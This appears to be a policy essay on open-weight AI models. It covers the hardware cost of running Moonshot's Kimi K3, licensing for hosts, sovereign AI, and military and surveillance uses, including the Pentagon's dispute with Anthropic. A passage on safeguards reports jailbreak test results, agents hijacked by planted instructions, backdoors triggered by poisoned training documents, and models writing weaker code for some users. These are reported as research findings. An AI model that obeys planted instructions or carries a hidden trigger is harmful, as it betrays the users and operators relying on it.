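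The lack of a known theft from a frontier laboratory is weak evidence that none has happened, because the victim may not notice and a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret. A state that stole weights would also be unlikely to publish them, so theft would mostly end one government's sole possession of a model by giving it to another government. An executive can do more to prevent theft than to block most other routes, because it can require guards, background checks and isolated computers at a few companies inside its own borders. The same measures would make it easier for the executive to take control of the models itself.

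### When copying would slow down

Secrecy would slow copying if it covered the models as well as the methods. OpenAI's silence about how it trained o1 delayed DeepSeek by only a few months, partly because anyone could use o1 and see that long reasoning worked. A company that kept its best model for its own staff or chosen customers would give rivals less to imitate and nothing to distil. Rivals would also lose a source of ideas if the open laboratories stopped publishing. In April 2026 Ho saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases.

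Rising costs would slow followers that cannot raise their own spending as fast. If the computing needed to match a given capability falls sixfold each year, a follower with a third of the leader's computing waits about seven months, and one with a tenth waits about fifteen. American companies are building data centres that will cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and weaker domestic chips limit their Chinese rivals. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, and Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said it may be widening. Smuggled, rented or Chinese-made chips could offset some of the Chinese companies' disadvantage.

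The leaders could also extend a short lead by using their own models for research. In April 2026, Ho described the gains from this as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If a leader kept its research AI and the methods it found private, its rivals might fall further behind even with a steady supply of chips.

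## Who can run an open model, and on whose machines

The best open models have grown so large that almost no individuals and few small organisations own machines that can run them. Most users rent time on someone else's machines, and the owner can still cut them off.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold its weights in the fast memory of its AI chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take

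2,800 ÷ 141 = 19.9,

or 20 chips, just to hold the model. In practice K3 is smaller. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company trained the model to work with weights rounded to four bits, or half a byte. That would cut the file to 1.4 terabytes, which fits on 10 chips. Willison (2026), in *27th July 2026*, gives the size of the published file as 1.56 terabytes, probably because some weights keep more than four bits. Holding it takes 12 chips.

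Twelve chips are still too few in practice. Servers usually hold eight each, and the chips also need memory for the conversations the model is handling. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the model-hosting company Umans AI, reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can't hold the weights. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on a server with eight B300s, which have more memory.

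| Set-up | Total chip memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s | 1,536 GB | Too small for the weights |
| 16 H200s | 2,256 GB | Runs K3 slowly, in one user's test |
| 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | Runs K3 with little room to spare |
| 16 B200s | 3,072 GB | vLLM's minimum for this type of chip |
| 64 or more chips | Varies | Moonshot's recommendation |

A user posted the H200 test results on Hugging Face within days of the release. The model took up about 103 gigabytes on each chip and left room for about 309,000 tokens of conversation, less than a third of the million that K3 can handle. Getting it to run took some skill. The user first tried vLLM, but a fault made it load 130 gigabytes onto each chip, which left too little room for conversations. Another free program, SGLang, worked after two fixes.

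In August 2026, the median price of renting eight B300s was about $66 an hour, according to Akash Network, or about $580,000 for a year of continuous use. In October, list prices collected by Thunder Compute ranged from $57 an hour at the cheapest provider to $142 at Amazon. Spheron (2026) offered the same machines for $54 in November at a "spot" rate, which usually means the provider can take them back at short notice. Buying a server costs $300,000 to $500,000, before electricity, cooling and staff. All these figures come from companies that sell computing, but they agree well enough to show that a university or a medium-sized company could afford to run K3, while hardly any private person could.

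### Why running a large model favours large hosts

K3 divides most of its weights into groups called experts and uses only 16 of the 896 groups at a time. About 104 billion weights, or 4% of the total, are used to calculate each token. The others must stay in memory because they may be needed for the next token. A single user therefore needs the whole machine but uses only a small part of its computing power.

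In the H200 test, one request on its own got 16.8 tokens a second. When the user sent 54 requests at once, the same chips produced 147 tokens a second in total, nearly nine times as much. Each request then ran at under 3 tokens a second, but each token cost about a ninth as much to produce. Unlike a host with thousands of customers, a small organisation usually can't keep its machines full all day.

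Moonshot charges $15 for a million tokens of output. At that price, an organisation renting eight B300s at the median rate would have to generate about 4.4 million tokens an hour, or 1,230 a second, before running K3 itself became cheaper. Moonshot also charges for reading prompts, so the threshold would be lower for work with long documents. But the H200 machines managed only about an eighth of the 1,230 tokens a second. For most organisations, then, running K3 privately costs more than using it as a service, but it gives them privacy and a supply that no supplier can interrupt.

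### Models that fit on one card

Someone with a single graphics card can run a smaller open model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer card matched the frontier within a year. The 32-billion-weight model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, for example, takes up 16 gigabytes at four bits per weight and fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes.

If the length of task that leading models can finish doubles every four months, a model a year behind can finish tasks only an eighth as long. Small models are still good enough to translate a letter, summarise a report or draft a complaint. People can run them on their own machines without a host, an account or an internet connection, which is the most complete independence that open weights offer.

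Epoch's finding predates the largest open models, and the lag for consumer cards may have changed since. K3 has more than four times as many weights as DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, while the memory of Nvidia's leading chips only doubled between the H200 and the B300. The best open models are therefore getting harder to run on small machines. Small models may keep up because developers can distil them from the large ones, but then their progress depends on somebody continuing to publish the large ones.

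### How many copies can run at once

A newspaper and a government that both have K3's weights may still be able to do very different amounts of work with them. Suppose the newspaper has the 16 H200s from the test and wants the model to write an assessment of about 400 words for each document in a leaked archive. At 147 tokens a second, the model would write about 25,000 assessments a day, ignoring the time it needs to read the documents, so an archive of a million documents would take 40 days.

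The European Union plans four or five computing sites of about 100,000 chips each, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A government that controlled one site could run 6,250 sets of 16 chips. If each set were as fast as the newspaper's, the government could make 155 million assessments a day. That would be enough to finish the same archive in under ten minutes, or to assess two messages a day from every person in a country of 77 million.

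The government's extra speed matters little for the archive, because the newspaper can tell its readers the same things 40 days later. The newspaper could also rent 640 chips and finish in a day, which would cost about $130,000 at the median B300 price, if a host would accept it as a customer. But the weights alone are almost useless for watching a population, because the newspaper could cover only 25,000 messages a day. The real gap in how many messages each could cover is probably wider, since a government would use a smaller, faster model to sort most of them.

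Companies have more chips than most governments. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre has about 550,000 chips, more than five times the size of a planned European site. They also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A president who wanted to run an open model on that scale would have to build the machines, rent them or take control of the companies that own them, whatever the price of the model itself.

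### Who uses open models, and where

Chinese open models led by most counts in 2026. The Manhattan Institute cites a Hugging Face report that they made up 41% of downloads from the site between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American open models. Users had built more than 151,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen, 2.6 times as many as from all of Meta's models. On OpenRouter, Chinese open models processed 1.2% of tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. By April 2026, models from Chinese laboratories processed more than 45% of the weekly total.

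These counts measure different things, and none of them measures all use. A download may be a student trying out a small model once, or a bank installing one that it will run for years. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare models and prices, so they are more likely than most companies to choose a cheap model. Businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in its figures. Together, the counts are good evidence that Chinese weights have become a normal choice for people who build software, but weaker evidence about the whole economy.

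American companies commonly run Chinese open models on American machines. Amazon, Microsoft and specialist hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks offer them. The Chinese developer doesn't see the customer's data and can't cut the customer off, but the American host can do both, and American officials can pressure the host. The customer can change hosts, which it could not do with a closed model. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, customers who used the two affected models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the order bound Anthropic. To withdraw an open model in the same way, officials would have to order every host to stop offering it.

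The hosts are still mostly in a few countries. The United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to the Sovereign AI Index, a survey by the Center for a New American Security that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The fifty highest-ranked models in the index all came from these two countries. The combined figure doesn't show how far the United States is ahead of China. Most of the machines belong to companies, over which the two governments have very different powers.

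### Moonshot's terms for hosts

Competition among hosts is supposed to prevent any supplier of open weights from gaining much power over users. Moonshot has weakened this protection by changing its licence. Willison explains that the licence for the earlier Kimi K2 only required very large businesses to display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue exceeds $20 million a year. The newsletter Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" and says almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

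The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT cites a Reuters report that Moonshot is asking for up to 30% of revenue in some of these agreements. Umans AI offered K3 from the day of release without a partnership deal. People who run the model for their own purposes don't need an agreement, and they may also modify it and sell what they make from it.

People who use an open model through a hosting company may have fewer rights than people who download it. Databricks, an American data company, offers Moonshot's models but forbids customers to use them or their output to build a competing AI system. A start-up that wanted to train its own model on the answers of Moonshot's K3 would be safer running its own copy of K3, if it could afford the machines.

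The agreements would also make sanctions against Moonshot more effective. Sanctions would bar large American hosts from signing an agreement or making payments under one, so those hosts would probably have to stop offering K3.

### Open weights as insurance

The order of June 2026 gave other governments a practical reason to want models they could run themselves. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that another country might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Open weights make a substitute for closed AI models much cheaper,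 because another company has already paid for the training.

Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for what a country without its own frontier laboratory could buy:

| What the state gets | Rough cost | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at home that run open or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Another government cutting off a foreign model |
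| Models fine-tuned for its languages and priorities | A few million dollars per model | Companies neglecting a small market |
| Its own testers and engineers | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use a model |
| Legal control of data and the right to audit | Modest | Foreigners seeing sensitive data |

By comparison, they expect a single frontier model to cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, and the cost to keep rising.

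These are estimates of scale, but hardware prices make the first one plausible. At $300,000 to $500,000 a server, $50 million buys 100 to 167 servers with eight B300s each, not counting buildings, power and staff. That is enough for 12 to 20 groups of the size Moonshot recommends for K3. At the speed of the H200 test, they could handle 2,700 to 4,500 requests at once, and the newer B300s should handle more. This would serve a finance ministry and a hospital network, but not a whole population using AI all day.

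Running a model domestically keeps work going when a foreign supplier withdraws, and it keeps the data inside the country. Woodward and Rogoyski think it is also enough for much of cyber defence, because sorting security logs, deciding which software to fix first and reviewing code don't need the most capable model. They are less confident about cases where attackers have better models than defenders, since open models still trail closed ones in hacking ability. They treat the domestic model as a minimum level of protection and advise governments to negotiate guaranteed access to closed models as well.

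National data centres give countries less independence than their size suggests. In the Sovereign AI Index, about 70% of national projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI since early 2024 and has published its own open models, called Falcon. It still uses American chips, and it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China to get them. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries will do better adapting open models than trying to train their own.

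### What a state with its own copy still needs from others

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that open weights are an instrument of state control, because a government that holds them does not depend on a vendor's policies, finances or staff. The paper is polemical, but this argument holds for a copy the government already has. The government still depends on other countries for chips and for the next model, and on its own testers to find out what the current one contains.

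After an export ban, a country can keep using the chips it has already bought, but it can't add to them or replace them. The choice of suppliers is narrow. vLLM's *Kimi K3* gives set-up instructions for chips from Nvidia and AMD, both American, and links to a version for Huawei's Ascend chips. A government can therefore depend less on Washington by buying from Beijing, or less on Beijing by buying from Washington, but it will find it hard to avoid both. In November 2026 Washington required licences for chip sales to countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, which could limit the machines those countries would use as a fallback. American officials could also make chip sales conditional on a buyer giving up Chinese models. Some buyers would accept terms of this kind, since the Emirates agreed to limits on Chinese cooperation.

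Future models depend on a few publishers, most of them Chinese. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Beijing might change its mind about open releases if, for example, somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. They recommend that governments keep copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained, along with machines to run them, rather than rely on a download site staying open. This protects governments from losing a model, but the model will still go out of date.

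A state that runs an open model for the public also has to add and maintain its own filters, and some models have weak safeguards to begin with. Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 evaluation in which CAISI tried common tricks for getting round refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. AI agents built on DeepSeek were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. Openness was not the cause, because OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted such hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. These results are a year old and are weak evidence about K3, but a ministry that gave an agent access to tax records would need to repeat the test.

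The hardest risk to check for is that the developer, or someone who tampered with the training text, has hidden something in the model. Nvidia's published description of K3 lists the size, source and labelling of its training data as undisclosed. Anthropic and AISI have shown that as few as 250 planted documents can give a language model a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Nobody has publicly found a hidden behaviour that a government planted in a Chinese model. Manhattan Institute also collects evidence of less dramatic problems. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. The consultancy Booz Allen found that three of four Chinese programming models wrote weaker code for users who said they worked for the American government.

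These findings may reflect side effects of training, such as teaching a model to avoid political subjects, and don't prove intent. The Manhattan Institute wants governments and companies to use American models, so it had reason to choose the most worrying examples. But a government that uses the code has the same problem whatever the cause. It can test the model on its own tasks and have people review what it writes, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski list testers and engineers among the things to buy.

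### Who gained independence, and who gained leverage

One way to measure independence is to count the people whom an executive would have to stop in order to take a model away.

| How people use the model | How capable it is | Whom an executive would have to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service | The most capable on sale | One company |
| Open model on a host's machines | Months behind | Each host, including foreign ones |
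| Open model on an organisation's own servers | Months behind | Each organisation with enough chips |
| Small model on a consumer card | Up to a year behind, on Epoch's 2025 finding | Each owner of a card |

The weakest open models give their users the most independence. Individuals have become more independent of both companies and governments, but only when they use models that run on their own machines. American businesses depend less on OpenAI and Anthropic and can use that to bargain over prices, but they are still within the American government's reach because the companies that host their models are. Smaller states have gained the most compared with their position before June 2026, because a modest budget now protects their essential services from a sudden decision in Washington, though few could afford to protect a whole economy this way.

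Some of these gains are shrinking as models grow. When the best open model needed one server, thousands of organisations could run it. As models need more chips, fewer organisations can run them, and the second and third rows of the table become more like the first. A government would find 20 large hosts much easier to deal with than 2,000 small ones.

The owners of large data centres have gained the most leverage, because they can sell K3 without having paid for its training and can keep their machines busy enough to run it cheaply. Chipmakers gain from every government that decides to run its own models, and the American officials who license chip exports gain influence over those governments' plans. Moonshot has some contractual power over the larger hosts, and Beijing can still decide whether there will be a next release. The American executive can't withdraw K3 worldwide by sending a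 letter to one company, as it did with Anthropic's models. To limit K3's use, it would have to act through American hosts and the supply of chips to other countries.

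## Governments as users of open models

A government can order the company that runs a closed model to cut off its customers, as the US government did with Anthropic in June 2026, but the company can also refuse to serve the government. A ministry that runs an open model on its own machines has no supplier that can refuse, so open weights can remove restraints on the executive as well as impose them.

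### What a supplier can refuse

When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply closed models for the Pentagon's classified work, it kept several restraints on their use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a contract that forbids unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information and any domestic policing by the military that the law doesn't already allow. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and the company's safety researchers are also involved. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* adds that OpenAI builds its own safeguards into the models. It also cites an Axios report that the models run only in the cloud, which keeps them out of "edge" devices such as autonomous weapons.

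Little of this would survive if the Pentagon used downloaded weights.

| Restraint in OpenAI's agreement | If the government ran downloaded weights |
|---|---|
| Contract limits on surveillance and policing | Only the licence applies, and the publisher cannot see whether anyone breaks it |
| Safeguards that OpenAI builds | The agency can remove them |
| OpenAI staff working with officials | Nobody from the publisher needs to know about the work |
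| Cloud only | The agency can use any machine large enough |

OpenAI accepted a loss of control over its weaker models. To learn what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, it trained versions that no longer refused dangerous requests, and it still released the original model's weights in August 2025. An army could use those weights to train a similar version.

When a supplier refuses a government request, outsiders may also learn what the government wanted. Contracts leave records even when nobody refuses. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the news site The Intercept sued to get documents about the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren questioned what the department tells Congress and the public about its use of the companies' tools. An agency that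 downloads a model signs no contract with the publisher, so outsiders would have fewer records to request, though the agency's payments for servers and contractors would still leave some.

### What open weights changed in the Anthropic dispute

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He also told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints", which Lawfare interprets as covering the safeguards inside a model as well as contract terms. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

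Claude was then the only chatbot on classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. By that point, gpt-oss had been publicly available to download for six months. Grogan argues that gpt-oss had already solved the Pentagon's problem, because an agency can run it on a network with no outside connection and without dealing with OpenAI. Grogan shows that this is possible but doesn't establish that the Pentagon did it.

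The Pentagon turned mainly to other closed models. It reached its agreement with OpenAI within hours of the ban. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude, and praised ChatGPT and Grok as replacements (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had also just added both models alongside Gemini on GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI platform (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Nothing in these accounts suggests that an open model took over much of Claude's work.

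Quality is one likely reason that agencies kept using closed models. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Obis, 2026) reports that federal workers widely considered Claude better than its competitors and that military users were slow to give it up. The National Security Agency reportedly went on using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model despite the ban. Officials seem to have preferred the most capable model they could get to a weaker open model that nobody could take away, and other companies were willing to sell them capable models.

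Open weights would have mattered more if every leading company had refused. The Pentagon could then have used the best open model it was allowed to use, so it would have lost at most the difference in ability between that model and the companies' models. This difference is larger for Washington than for most governments because of American bans on purchasing Chinese models. Amazon's Ergo is about three months further behind the frontier than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

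If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, it could not have refused the Pentagon the use of that version. But its refusal had limited force, because a government can punish a supplier or switch to another. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the Pentagon could have ended the contract or invited new bids. By declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk instead, it gave other companies a reason not to refuse. The Pentagon did not need open weights to get around one supplier's objections, but a small state buying from a single foreign company might have needed them.

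### Open models on closed American networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its secret and most highly classified networks. One aim is to prevent dependence on a single vendor, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements* from the War Department (the administration's new name for the Defense Department). Nvidia's agreement centres on its open-weight Nemotron models. Another of the eight, the start-up Reflection AI, works on open models but had not yet released one, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

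Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department" (Breaking Defense (2026), *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*). The announcements gave no availability date for any of the models. In June the software company Palantir presented a system, built on Nemotron, that lets agencies run and control open models in their own environments (Edwards (2026), *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*). This is good evidence that officials want open models on classified networks, but weak evidence that anyone there relies on them.

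Wired reported in November 2025 that defence contractors were testing OpenAI's gpt-oss for use on computers without an internet connection, and that some found it performed worse than other open models. One company has further trained the smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, for military tasks. The model runs on a soldier's own device, where it answers questions about stored documents and links to its sources. This could put an OpenAI model on the kind of field device from which OpenAI's contract reportedly excludes its closed models. The product is known from its maker's own account, which does not show how many soldiers use it.

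In a 2026 opinion article for Fortune, retired general James "Spider" Marks welcomes the mix of suppliers, arguing that no commander would accept a weapon system or communications network that fails if one supplier does. Having several suppliers also makes it harder for any one of them to insist on limits. Newer companies told Reuters that the military now clears them for secret and top-secret work in under three months, down from 18 months or more, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*.

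Agencies that use open models still rely on vendors. The Pentagon could have downloaded Nemotron without asking Nvidia, but it signed an agreement under which Nvidia provides resources to deploy it. A contractor such as Palantir may know what an agency does with a model and could stop helping. The agency would keep the weights, but it would need its own engineers to keep using the model.

### Military, police and censorship use in China and elsewhere

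The best-known military case is ChatBIT, a tool that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described in a June 2024 paper. They built it by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 military dialogue records. The paper became widely known when Reuters reported on it that November. Meta said that the researchers did not have permission to use the model this way, but it could not withdraw their copy. The paper is good evidence that the experiment took place, but it does not state whether the army ever used the tool. Days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

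Since then Chinese units have had strong domestic models. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed procurement notices, patents and research papers, and found DeepSeek named in about a dozen army tenders from that year and Alibaba's Qwen in one. The state arms maker Norinco had also announced a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. A tender records what a unit wanted to buy, and a manufacturer's announcement is advertising, so these are better evidence of intention than of working systems. Open weights also matter less in China as a way around a supplier's veto, because the country's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to support state intelligence work, and a laboratory in Hangzhou has little freedom to refuse in any case. The state's main gain is that each ministry, district or police force can install a good model cheaply.

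Much government use of open models is for ordinary administration. The Futian district of Shenzhen announced in February 2025 that it was using 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek for documents and other routine tasks. The district was promoting itself as modern, but there is little reason to doubt that it installed the model.

In February 2025 OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts whose users were debugging code and writing sales material for a surveillance tool that would scan Western social media for posts about protests in China. The users said they passed the results to Chinese authorities. OpenAI found that the tool appeared to run on a version of Llama, so the ban could take away the users' programming assistant but could not shut down the tool. The code and the users' descriptions are fairly good evidence that somebody was building the tool, but OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese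 agency used it.

There is less evidence that governments use open models for censorship. A dataset that leaked in March 2025 contained about 133,000 examples meant to teach a language model to flag politically sensitive posts, on subjects such as corruption, rural poverty and Taiwan. Nothing in the dataset identified the model, so the leak doesn't show that open weights were used.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that sent requests to an open Qwen programming model and ran the commands the model returned. The technical evidence is strong because the team had the malware itself. The team attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, which could have blocked the requests.

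### Courts, legislatures and journalists with the same weights

The people whose job is to restrain an executive can download these models too. A newspaper or a parliament could use them for scrutiny, and a court could use one to analyze sealed files that it may not send to a company. There are few documented cases of such institutions using open models to check an executive. The scrutiny of the Pentagon's AI deals in 2026 came through The Intercept's lawsuit, Warren's letter and Anthropic's court case, and open models played no reported part in them.

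In a project from early 2024 that has since ended, the French tax authority, part of the executive, fine-tuned a Llama model to summarise the thousands of amendments that members of parliament propose to bills, so that civil servants could prepare ministers' responses faster. It published the model and the training data, so members of parliament could have used the same tool to follow each other's amendments, or the government's.

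Known cases of reporters and opposition groups using open models may be scarce partly because few are recorded. Army units publish tenders and districts publish press releases, but a reporter who runs a small model on a laptop has no reason to tell anyone and may have good reasons not to. Opposition groups in authoritarian states would hide such use. Closed services are also easier to use and often better for work that isn't secret, so many people who could use open models this way probably pay for a subscription instead.

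### Who gains more from the same model

A model that reads quickly is most useful to whoever has the most unread material. Suppose an institution can examine only the documents that it holds, and only as many as its staff have time to read:

documents examined = the smaller of (documents held, documents staff can read).

A hypothetical tax ministry has 50 million returns and inspectors who can read 500,000 a year. An open-weight model that reads all the returns multiplies what the ministry examines by 100. A newspaper has 10,000 documents from a lawsuit, and its reporters can read 2,000. With the same model, it can examine five times as many. If a court then orders the release of another 500,000 documents, the newspaper can examine 510,000, which is 255 times what its reporters could read alone. The numbers are invented and leave out the work of checking the model's mistakes, but the example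 suggests that open weights help outsiders far more in a country where outsiders can force the government to disclose its records.

Institutions differ greatly in how they get such records, and in what they can do with the results.

| Institution | How it gets records | What it can do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | Collects them routinely and can demand more | Arrest, fine, refuse a permit |
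| Court | Orders the parties to disclose them | Bind officials, if they obey |
| Legislature | Subpoenas, usually only if the majority agrees | Change laws and cut budgets |
| Local government | Its own files | Run its services differently, or sue |
| Journalists | Information requests, lawsuits, leaks | Publish |
| Opposition groups | Public records and leaks | Campaign, or sue |

The executive's advantage in bulk work such as surveillance comes from its records and legal powers as well as its computers. Courts and legislatures that can compel disclosure gain a comparable advantage in the narrower job of examining what officials did. Where they can't compel disclosure, an open model adds little to what an opposition group can find out, while the police can apply it to everything they already collect.

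Staff and procedures could slow the executive down. An American official told Vincent that the same work took 20 minutes with Claude at home and four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil did not let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. That is one person's estimate, and it seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's statement that its personnel had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform. A newsroom of ten people can change how it works in a week, so small organisations may benefit more from a new model for a while. A government can remove this disadvantage by buying better tools and training its staff.

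Being able to run a model without a supplier matters more to the executive's opponents than to the executive. A president whose supplier refuses a request can threaten, replace or punish the company, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic illustrates. An opposition party has none of these options if its supplier closes its account under government pressure. If other closed suppliers face the same pressure, an open model on the party's own machines may be the only capable one left.
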